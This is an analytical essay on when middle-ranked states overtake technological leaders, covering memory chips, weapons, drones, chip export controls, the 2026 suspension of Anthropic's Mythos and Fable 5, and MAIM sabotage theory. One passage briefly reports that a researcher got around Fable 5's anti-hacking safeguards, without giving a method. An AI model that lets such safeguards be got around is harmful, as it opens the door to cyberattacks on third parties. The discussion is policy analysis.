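| Return of the old leader | Higher initial capabilities in its firms and a strong national system of innovation | Italian wine in the 2000s |

A change of leader was also more likely when each further investment in the technology brought a larger gain than the last. A newcomer that has moved ahead on the new technology can then pull away quickly. These increasing returns would presumably also protect a leader that adopts the technology in time.

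Ireland's software industry began to catch up with the American one but never took the lead. At the end of the 1990s Ireland was one of the world's largest exporters of software, although much of that software came from the Irish operations of American companies such as Microsoft. Ireland also had promising firms of its own, such as Iona Technologies, which sold software that helped different computer systems work together. An American company bought Iona in 2008. Lee and Malerba think aborted catch-ups usually happen because firms fail to move on to more valuable products or lack a system that supports them when technology changes. Another possibility, based on the simulation, is that the opening was never large enough.

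Samsung of Korea held its lead in DRAM memory chips because, unlike the Japanese producers before it, it kept investing after it got ahead. From 1993 to 2000 it spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM as the average of the four main Japanese producers. Shin adds that the technology changed in ways that favoured the leader. Samsung could use old DRAM lines to make flash memory, which keeps its data without power, so each plant earned money for longer. DRAM also became less of a commodity. A chip had to meet about ten technical standards in the early 1990s, but the later DDR2 type had to meet about 330, and the leader had the most influence over them.

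Korea's lead also spread beyond one firm. In 2001 a senior Samsung engineer moved to Hynix and introduced Samsung's production methods, and Hynix became the second-largest DRAM producer. This fits Brezis and colleagues' assumption that experience tends to stay inside a country.

The United States and Australia won large shares of the wine export market in the 1990s without driving out France and Italy. Many new drinkers in Britain, America and Scandinavia liked the newcomers' simpler wines, while European rules made it hard for producers there to adapt. Italy recovered much of its position in the 2000s, as tastes became more sophisticated and Asian demand grew. Lee and Malerba find that changes in demand tend to leave room for both old and new leaders, whereas a large change in technology can ruin the old leader quickly.

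The simulation can help check that these explanations are consistent, but it is weak evidence that they are true, because its designers knew the histories and built the model to reproduce them. The model also doesn't fit memory chips well, because it depends on disruptive new technologies. Shin stresses that Japanese and Korean firms followed the same technical path as the leaders and beat them mainly at manufacturing.

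### Creative insecurity

These accounts do not explain why some countries accepted the cost of catching up for so long. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argues that countries innovate more when threats from abroad outweigh conflicts at home, a condition he calls creative insecurity.

Like Mokyr, Taylor thinks groups harmed by new technology use politics to resist it. If domestic conflict is the main worry, a government will tend to buy off or protect these groups. If people fear a foreign enemy or economic threat, they are more willing to accept the losses and to pay for research and education. A country that must import its weapons, fuel or food also needs exports valuable enough to pay for them.

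Taylor supports this with statistical comparisons and case studies of countries in Asia, Europe and the Americas. Israel, Taiwan and South Korea fit his theory well, because all three faced hostile neighbours and became strong in high technology. He also argues that no particular set of institutions or policies explains national differences well, since successful countries have used very different ones. He uses creative insecurity to explain why a government bothers to make its policies work.

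Brazil is a counterexample, at least for a single industry. In the decades when Embraer was learning to build airliners, no neighbour seriously threatened Brazil, and the country had severe inequality, a debt crisis and very high inflation. A military government founded Embraer partly for national security, but creative insecurity requires the outside threat to be greater than the conflict at home. Taylor could reply that his theory concerns a country's overall rate of innovation, and that Brazil has been weak by most national measures. If so, the theory is little help in predicting whether a country can win one particular race.

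The theory also doesn't explain the timing well. North Korea had threatened the South since before the war of 1950, so the threat can't explain why Korean firms entered memory chips in the 1980s. The Korean government, which should have felt the threat most, was sceptical of Samsung's plan. Insecurity may help explain why Korea had invested so much in industry and engineers by then, but it is a less convincing explanation for the decision to enter memory chips.

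### What the winners had in common

All four winners already had experience in related work. Samsung had mass-produced consumer electronics, Nokia had made analogue phones, Embraer had built propeller aircraft for decades, and ASML had inherited Philips's research. They ranked behind the leaders, but each had reached the stage of gradual catch-up before its chance came.

The four latecomers all concentrated on one part of an industry. Korea took the lead in memory chips while American firms kept it in microprocessors, and Embraer did not try to build large airliners. A country with a much smaller economy can match or exceed a frontrunner's spending in a narrow field. The latecomers also bought whatever they could not make well. In 1989 Korea still imported 97 percent of its chip-making equipment, and Embraer and ASML relied on foreign suppliers for some of their most important components.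 Foreign customers mattered just as much, because none of the four had a home market large enough to support a world leader.

Most of these companies had a backer to cover early losses. Samsung's chip business had the rest of the Samsung group, Embraer had the Brazilian state, and ASML had Philips. Nokia is a partial exception, because it sold many of its other businesses in the 1990s to concentrate on telecommunications. Government roles varied widely. Brazil's government created Embraer, Korea's doubted Samsung, and Finland benefited from a standard agreed across Europe.

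In every case the leaders also made decisions that helped the newcomers. Japanese chipmakers moved money into other products, Motorola stayed with analogue phones, Bombardier stretched an old design, and Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV. Without those decisions, the newcomers might have remained strong followers.

Shin thinks latecomers have better prospects in fields that need a lot of capital than in those that depend mainly on design, because a country with money and determination can build a factory faster than it can develop rare skills. Even there, he regards success as the exception. He counts only two changes of leader in the main branches of the chip industry in more than fifty years, both in memory. ASML shows that a latecomer can also win where design is extremely difficult, but EUV came into mass use about 35 years after the company was founded.

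Some companies had the same advantages and still lost. Taiwanese memory makers benefited from the same price floor as Korean ones but never took the lead. Hyundai and LG, also large Korean groups, followed Samsung into stacking and larger wafers, but their memory businesses merged to become Hynix, which nearly collapsed. Preparation, focus and patient money therefore seem necessary to compete but not enough to win.

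## When have middle-ranked states led in weapons?

Samsung could take the lead in memory chips by selling more of them than its competitors. But a state that wants to lead in weapons usually has to pay for the early versions itself, and its armed forces then have to learn to fight with them. Scholars of international security have proposed two theories to predict which states can do this.

### Cost and organisation

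The American political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The diffusion of military power* that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to change to use it. He calls this theory adoption capacity. High costs favour rich states, while a need for major reorganisation favours smaller and nimbler ones, because a large, successful force has many senior officers whose status depends on the old methods.

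Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation. Horowitz therefore thinks they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else, according to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a lot of reorganisation. Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals were attached to battleships and mainly wanted aircraft to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed.

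Prussia is a better example of a middle-ranked state taking the lead. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) points out that every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-nineteenth century. Prussia, which had about half as many people as Austria or France, was the first to work out how to use them together to move and direct large armies quickly. It defeated Austria in 1866 and led the German states to victory over France in 1870–71. Other armies then copied its methods.

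The theory is easier to apply to cost than to organisation. Analysts can estimate the price of a warship in advance, but Horowitz admits that it is hard to tell whether an armed force is open to change until it has tried. Analysts therefore risk explaining every success by flexibility and every failure by the lack of it.

### Complexity

Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness depends on copying being cheaper and faster than inventing. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this was true of weapons a century ago but no longer is. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The parts have to work together, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Engineers learn to avoid these faults by building and testing, and they never write down much of what they learn. The knowledge is also spread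 over thousands of people, so a spy or defector can take only a small part of it.

Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s, it had few records of how to make it and almost no experienced staff left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy the best weapon of the day, one of which was Germany's effort to match HMS Dreadnought. Britain commissioned the battleship in 1906, and it had the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design. Germany still caught up within three to five years. Its civilian industry helped a great deal, since the steelmaker Krupp could make 6-inch armour about as strong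 as 8-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 percent of British ones.

Horowitz argues that the race reopened because the Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had far more of them to lose. Gilli and Gilli's account of the same case explains why Germany could build the new ships.

In the late 1990s, China began work on a stealth fighter, an aircraft that is hard to detect by radar. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and China obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. But its J-20 entered service only in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, with older, underpowered engines and a shape that was easier to detect than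 the F-22's. Reported prices of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22 imply that China saved only 16 to 30 percent per aircraft.

Comparing the Dreadnought with stealth aircraft may exaggerate how much has changed. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that the Dreadnought mostly combined existing components, so precision-guided weapons are a closer modern equivalent. It says that missiles have spread more easily than stealth aircraft, and that states sign treaties against proliferation because technical barriers alone aren't high enough to prevent it.

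China has also made much more progress since 2019. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a January 2026 report from the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that J-20 production rose from about 20 a year in 2020 to 120 in 2025, and calls the latest version technologically mature. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, reports an estimate of about 500 deliveries by the middle of the year. By comparison, the US Air Force has 185 F-22s. Chinese engines have replaced the Russian ones China used to rely on.

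Gilli and Gilli's article would have led most readers to expect slower progress from China, though they never said that China would fail. Their main claim, that copying a very complex weapon takes a long time and a lot of money, still looks right. It is discouraging for middle-ranked states, because few could spend $22 billion on engines and then wait several years for good ones.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

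In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. They underestimated the amount, but their calculation persuaded the British government to set up a group of scientists called the MAUD Committee. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. It estimated that a plant producing enough uranium-235 for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, according to the text reproduced by the Nuclear Museum.

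The American programme was less advanced than Britain's. OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, part of a US government history, calls the British work the most influential study of whether a bomb was possible. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, received a draft days after a disappointing report from American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Birmingham, then travelled to the United States to press the case for a bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, one American recalls Oliphant saying that the bomb would cost $25 million and that Britain "didn't have the money or the manpower".

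He was right about Britain but much too optimistic about the cost. An early American study held by the National Security Archive put the cost of a separation plant at up to $100 million. The largest separation plant the Americans built, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, cost about $500 million, or 25 times the MAUD estimate at the wartime exchange rate. The whole American programme, the Manhattan Project, cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. The British economy was about a third the size of the American one and was already fully committed to the war.

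Britain also missed its best chance to bargain. In late 1941 the Americans suggested a joint project, and the British, who were ahead, responded coolly. By July 1942 the minister in charge, John Anderson, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". The Americans now had less need of a partner. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, British scientists joined the American project, and most of them went to Los Alamos, where they helped design the bomb. None could enter the plants that made plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb.

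The partnership hardly outlasted the war. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue it, but American officials couldn't find their copy of the agreement. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, doubted the document was genuine even after London sent a photocopy, according to the UK Defence Journal. State Department records show that the Americans also rejected a British proposal of April 1946, arguing that the United Nations Charter would require them to report the new terms. In August President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which ended nuclear cooperation with all other countries from 1 January 1947.

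Britain built its own bomb anyway and tested it in 1952. The act could keep documents from British scientists, but those who had worked at Los Alamos remembered much of what they had learned there, as Gilli and Gilli's account of knowledge would predict. British governments worried constantly about cost, though according to a British Academy volume, France almost always bore a burden several times higher than Britain's for its own nuclear force. The Americans resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had developed a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had shocked Washington by launching a satellite.

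Horowitz's theory fits this case well. Britain led in the science for about a year, while the work consisted of calculations and small experiments, but it could not keep the lead once the work required factories the size of towns.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, two years after the United States had announced its own satellite programme. The Soviet Union was a superpower rather than a middle-ranked state, but its economy was only about two-fifths the size of the American one on Maddison's estimates.

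The Soviet Union launched the first satellite partly because its nuclear warheads were heavy. Soviet engineers had to build a very powerful missile, the R-7, to carry one to the United States, and it could easily put an 84-kilogram satellite into orbit. American warheads were becoming lighter, so American missiles could be smaller. The Soviet chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had planned a large scientific satellite, but it fell behind schedule, so he launched a simple one with a radio transmitter instead.

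The Americans could probably have launched the first satellite. The US government had chosen Vanguard, a new rocket for scientific use, over the army's missile-based rocket. In September 1956 the army flew a rocket more than 5,000 kilometres with a dummy upper stage. A working stage might have put a satellite in orbit a year before Sputnik. The Vanguard rocket exploded on its first attempt to launch a satellite in December 1957, and the army launched the first American satellite eight weeks later.

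That gave the Soviet Union the four-month lead in Bostrom's table. Soviet rockets could lift heavier loads than American ones until 1964, when the American Saturn I first reached orbit. The Soviet advantage in long-range missiles, which mattered more in a war, was much smaller than Americans feared. By late 1961 the United States had more of these missiles in service.

Horowitz's rule about cost would favour the United States here, but it applies to what a state can spend on one weapon, and the Soviet government could give rockets priority over almost everything else. The satellite also added little to the cost of a missile the country was already building. Gilli and Gilli think giving a weapon this kind of priority was enough while weapons were fairly simple, and that growing complexity explains why the Soviet Union fell behind from the 1970s. A middle-ranked state could benefit as Korolev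 did if it already had the equipment that a new race turned out to need, but it would have much less chance of deliberately outspending a superpower.

### Drones since 2020

The United States and Israel pioneered modern military drones, but Turkey, Iran and Ukraine have each led in some part of the field since 2020. All three faced armed enemies, so they fit the idea of creative insecurity better than Brazil did.

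Turkey succeeded with the Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven drone that can stay in the air for about a day and carries small guided bombs. The United States had refused to sell Turkey armed drones, so the Turkish company Baykar developed one. Each TB2 cost roughly $5 million, perhaps a sixth as much as the larger American Reaper, and used parts from civilian suppliers, including an Austrian engine made for light aircraft. In 2020 Turkey used it in Syria, and Azerbaijan used it to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences. By 2025 more than 30 countries had ordered it. Baykar reported exports of $1.8 billion for 2024 and claimed about 60 percent of the world export market for military drones.

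Iran took the lead in a narrow class of weapon, cheap long-range drones that explode on their target. Estimates of the Shahed-136's production cost usually range from $20,000 to $50,000, while a cruise missile can cost over $1 million. Russia bought Shaheds in 2022 and then began to make its own version, the Geran. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated Russian output at about 2,700 a month in mid-2025. RUSI reports that Russia now sends hundreds of these drones along with its missiles, which makes the missiles harder to stop. In December 2025 the United States announced that it had sent a squadron of its own cheap attack drones, modelled on the Shahed, to the Middle East.

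Ukraine leads in using small drones in very large numbers. Its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, up from about 1.5 million in 2024. A pilot steers an FPV drone through its camera, and a basic one costs around $500. Ukrainian units tell manufacturers what failed, often within days, and the manufacturers change the next batch. In 2024 Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones. According to Horowitz, the US Air Force has been slower to invest in drones because fighter pilots dominate the service. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones close to Russian airbases and used them to destroy at least seven bombers, by RUSI's count.

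These leads are narrow, and some have already shrunk. Russian air defences made the TB2 much less useful in Ukraine after the first months of the war. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of the roughly 1,000 drones that Iran launched in June 2025. Russia makes Iran's design in large numbers. It also began large-scale use of FPV drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, before Ukraine did. China dominates the civilian drone industry and supplies many of the motors, batteries and cameras in Ukrainian drones. The most advanced military drones still come from the United States and China.

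Gilli and Gilli expected drones to become almost as complex and costly as manned aircraft. Advanced drones have moved in that direction, but the ones that changed the war in Ukraine are much simpler. Their makers could rely on civilian industry, as German shipbuilders did before 1914. The theory therefore seems to apply to complex weapons, and a state can sometimes avoid the difficulty of building one by finding a simpler weapon that does enough of the same job.

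### Which weapons allow an upset?

A low price per unit helps a middle-ranked state most directly, because it can afford to make many versions and loses little when one fails. A Ukrainian company can test a hundred FPV drones for about $50,000, while a single failed prototype could ruin a small country's fighter programme. Danish wind turbine makers had the same advantage over the American firms that started with huge machines.

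A state that can buy commercial parts has less to build for itself. Britain in 1941 needed a new industry before it could make one atomic bomb, whereas Baykar, the Turkish company that makes the TB2 drone, could buy an engine. But foreign suppliers can stop selling. Canada stopped exports of the TB2's camera in 2020 because of the fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia, and Turkey had to switch to a Turkish one.

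Fast feedback from use may be the hardest advantage for a rich state to buy. The United States can outspend Ukraine many times over, but it can't reproduce the feedback Ukraine gets from daily combat in a terrible war against a large army that is also adapting. But Russia gets the same feedback, which is one reason Ukraine's lead over it has been so small.

A middle-ranked state is unlikely to be the first to get a weapon that needs huge plants, a long series of specialised tests or thousands of experienced engineers. The atomic bomb needed the plants, and stealth fighters need the tests and the engineers. A middle-ranked state can still acquire such weapons later, as Britain did. A lead in cheap weapons is hard to keep, because anything that Turkey or Iran can make from commercial parts is fairly easy for others to make too. Horowitz's theory suggests that such a lead will last longer if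 using the weapons well requires changes that larger forces resist.

Some military uses of AI are likely to spread more easily than others. In a 2018 article, Horowitz compares AI to electricity and predicts that military uses close to commercial software will spread quickly, while those that need exceptional computing power or purely military research will favour rich states. Cheap battlefield autonomy is in the first group. In an interview with Schneider, in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, says that average FPV drone pilots in Ukraine hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, but more than 80 percent with AI guiding the final approach, after about half an hour's training. In the same interview, Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for the wider trend, in which nearly everyone can now afford accurate weapons in large numbers.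 He treats frontier AI separately and is much less certain about it, because nobody knows how far better models will translate into military strength, and governments may be slow to adopt them. Frontier models are closer to the atomic bomb because training them takes so much computing power, although they have commercial customers and cost far less to run than to train. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors the means of destruction. A middle-ranked country could plausibly lead in AI-guided drones, as Ukraine may already do, without being close to the lead in frontier models.

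## How do leading countries respond to a challenger?

The McMahon Act of 1946 shut even Britain out of American nuclear work. A leading country can also use trade rules against a challenger, and its companies can buy the challenger's best firms. In AI, the United States has so far responded mainly by withholding chips and, for a few weeks in June 2026, models. Some strategists expect states to go further and sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead.

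### Trade pressure: the chip agreement of 1986

Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the DRAM memory chip market fell from 70 to 20 percent, while Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75 percent (Irwin, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, 1996). The worst year was 1985, when a brief slowdown in computer sales shrank the market by 60 percent. Of the American companies that sold DRAMs to others, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business.

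American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of dumping, meaning selling abroad below cost, and said that Japan's market was closed to them. American firms had 83 percent of sales at home and 55 percent in Europe, but only 11 percent in Japan. Irwin doubts that dumping caused their losses, because Japanese firms were also losing money and their share of the American market fell after 1984. Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, simulated the life of a DRAM generation. He found that producers, whose costs fall as they gain experience, would sell below average cost for a time even if they were not trying to drive out competitors.

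American law would still have imposed heavy duties, so Japan settled. Under the agreement of September 1986, the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum export price for each Japanese company every quarter. Japan also agreed to monitor prices in other countries. A secret letter recorded that the American industry expected slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years.

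Japan's trade ministry had no power to set prices, so it pressed companies to make fewer chips. Cheap chips kept turning up in other Asian markets, and in April 1987 President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. After that, Japanese firms largely complied.

Irwin reports in his longer study, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, that a common type of DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although such prices normally fall every year. Strong demand for computers and the production cuts both contributed to the rise. Japanese producers reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 on the next generation of DRAM alone. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese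 firms made about 90 percent of the memory chips, so they collected most of the extra profit. The floor also didn't apply inside Japan, where computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their American competitors.

The agreement did not bind Korean firms. Samsung, Goldstar (now LG) and Hyundai could charge the higher world price and make as many chips as they liked. A newcomer with costs of, for example, $2.50 a chip would have lost 30 cents on each one at a price of $2.20 and made a dollar at $3.50. Irwin thinks the higher prices sped up Korean entry, and Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, adds that Taiwanese firms took the same opportunity. According to Los Angeles Times (1988), American computer makers were complaining by June 1988 that the agreement had given their Japanese and South Korean competitors an edge.

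The United States achieved one of its goals when foreign firms' share of the Japanese market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992. But no American company returned to making DRAMs, and a joint venture meant to revive production collapsed in 1990 before making any. Irwin attributes the later American recovery to microprocessors and custom chips, and thinks the agreement had little to do with it.

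In April 1992 Micron brought a dumping case against Korean chipmakers. The Commerce Department first proposed a duty of 87.4 percent on Samsung's chips, then cut it to 0.74 percent after examining the company's costs. By then Samsung was taking the lead in DRAM, and a duty that small could hardly have stopped it. The semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan helped Samsung only because Samsung was already making memory chips when the two countries' trade dispute began.

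### Absorption: Google and DeepMind

In January 2014 Google bought the London company DeepMind, which was then about three years old and had no product to sell. Most reports put the undisclosed price at about £400 million, or roughly $650 million. Facebook had also been interested. Google wanted some of the best AI researchers in the world, and the American government played no part in the purchase, but the deal put Britain's strongest contender under American ownership.

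Britain kept most of DeepMind's people and buildings. The laboratory stayed in London, where it built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The laboratory has trained many researchers who now work elsewhere in Britain.

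Britain lost control of DeepMind, along with most of the future profits. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence and failed to get it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, and the merged laboratory makes the Gemini models. The British government can tax and regulate the London office, but an American company owns the models, so the American government has more control over who may use them.

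An independent DeepMind would probably not have given Britain the lead. The laboratory lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt, nearly three times the reported purchase price. Few British investors would have covered such losses. OpenAI, which started as an independent laboratory in 2015, soon needed billions of dollars from Microsoft. Britain probably gave up a small chance of leading in return for a large laboratory it could not otherwise have afforded.

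A British law in force since January 2022 lets ministers block takeovers on national security grounds and requires buyers to notify the government of many deals involving AI companies. This would make it harder for a foreign company to buy a company like DeepMind, but the law doesn't provide funding for the computers such a company needs.

### Denial: chips and rented computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Earlier controls on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei failed at first because other countries also made chips. When the United States limited American chip sales to Huawei in 2019, Bown recounts, the company bought chips from Taiwan and South Korea instead. The United States then threatened to withhold American software and equipment from any chipmaker that kept supplying Huawei.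 This threat had more force because chipmakers in other countries needed American tools to make advanced chips.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips and capped the computing power that most other countries could import (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Allies in the capped group objected, and the Trump administration dropped the rule four months later.

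The controls on China still let Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, so the limit rules out training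 a frontier model.

Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies. The US government thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to end up in China, so a country can lose easy access to chips even if it isn't challenging anyone.

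Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, is especially exposed to US restrictions because it rents the computers it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that if the company loses all its foreign computing power, it expects to go a year or more between major releases instead of six months. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

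The effect on Moonshot's position depends on how good each model is when it comes out. Suppose each new Kimi model is five months behind the frontier at release and falls another month behind every month until the next one. Moonshot would then be eight months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and eleven months behind if it released one every twelve. The slower schedule would set it back three months, or more if the chip shortage also makes each model worse.

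Unnamed people close to the company made the forecast within days of the rule taking effect, and they assumed a complete loss of access. Moonshot is already trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says the Chinese chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. But Zhipu and DeepSeek, two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Triolo expects it to be clear in 2027 whether those systems can sustain long training runs.

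### June 2026: denial reaches the allies

American allies had usually been able to buy whatever American AI companies sold. Early in June 2026, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use in hacking. An Amazon researcher then reportedly found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

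On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

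The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which lets it require a licence from a single company without publishing a rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) doubted that either applied. Customers use these models over the internet, which export rules had not treated as an export.

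On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos again. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Fable became available abroad again on 1 July, 19 days after the cut-off, with tighter safeguards. The government later lifted its restrictions on both companies.

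The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Businesses in allied countries had lost access in the middle of their work, generally with no right to compensation. The US government had acted because it feared hacking, and no ally was threatening its lead. But the episode showed that the government could cut off every foreign user within hours, and it still has not published criteria that allies could plan around. The November chip rule even removed the Diffusion Rule's formal category for the weights of advanced models, while the power behind the June letter remains in force.

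### Does denial slow a challenger or spur it on?

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June cut-off with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility prompted Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. An American refusal to sell likewise led Turkey to develop its TB2 drone.

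These substitutes took a long time to build. Galileo made Europe independent of GPS, but it began its first services only in December 2016, 21 years after GPS became fully operational in 1995. Until then, the United States had the only Western system. The delay is usually shorter for anything that people can copy. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 it had largely dropped the restrictions.

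Chips are much harder to copy than encryption, so controls on them should slow a challenger for longer. China has the engineers, the money and a large enough home market to support its own chip industry, and the controls give Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips even while they are worse. A middle-ranked country would have the same reason to build a chip industry, but it usually lacks the engineers, money or market to do so. If the United States blocked sales of Nvidia chips to France, French laboratories would have no domestic supplier, and creating one might take decades.

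Access to models is easier to replace, at least in part, because a foreign government can run an open-weight model on its own computers. The June cut-off therefore probably encouraged substitutes more than it slowed anyone down. It gave governments such as South Korea's, which already wanted their own model, a better argument for paying for one.

Whether the leader benefits from denying technology to a challenger depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. If an early lead compounds, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s would come too late to matter. If leads fade within a year, the United States will have gained little time and lost customers to new competitors. The evidence so far is mixed. Four years of chip controls did not stop Moonshot from coming close to the frontier in July 2026, but the company relied on American chips that the earlier controls had not stopped it from renting.

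### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival dominate them. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

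Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that built superintelligence first could dominate every other state if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Its rivals would have good reason to prevent both outcomes. They could begin by spying, then corrupt a training run with a covert cyberattack, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. A state that expects this would not make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in this position.

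In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that governments may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. They could miss a breakthrough, or start a conflict over one that hadn't happened. Defenders of the theory can answer that the largest data centres are visible from space and that AI companies are not very good at keeping spies out. That answer is weaker for an advance in algorithms, which a small team could make without any new buildings. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a state being willing to attack first, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

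Nobody has publicly tested the theory on a frontier AI project, but states have sabotaged nuclear programmes. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put more effort into a secret weapons programme. Both attacks caused some delay, but the bombing may also have strengthened Iraq's motive to build a bomb, much as denial can.

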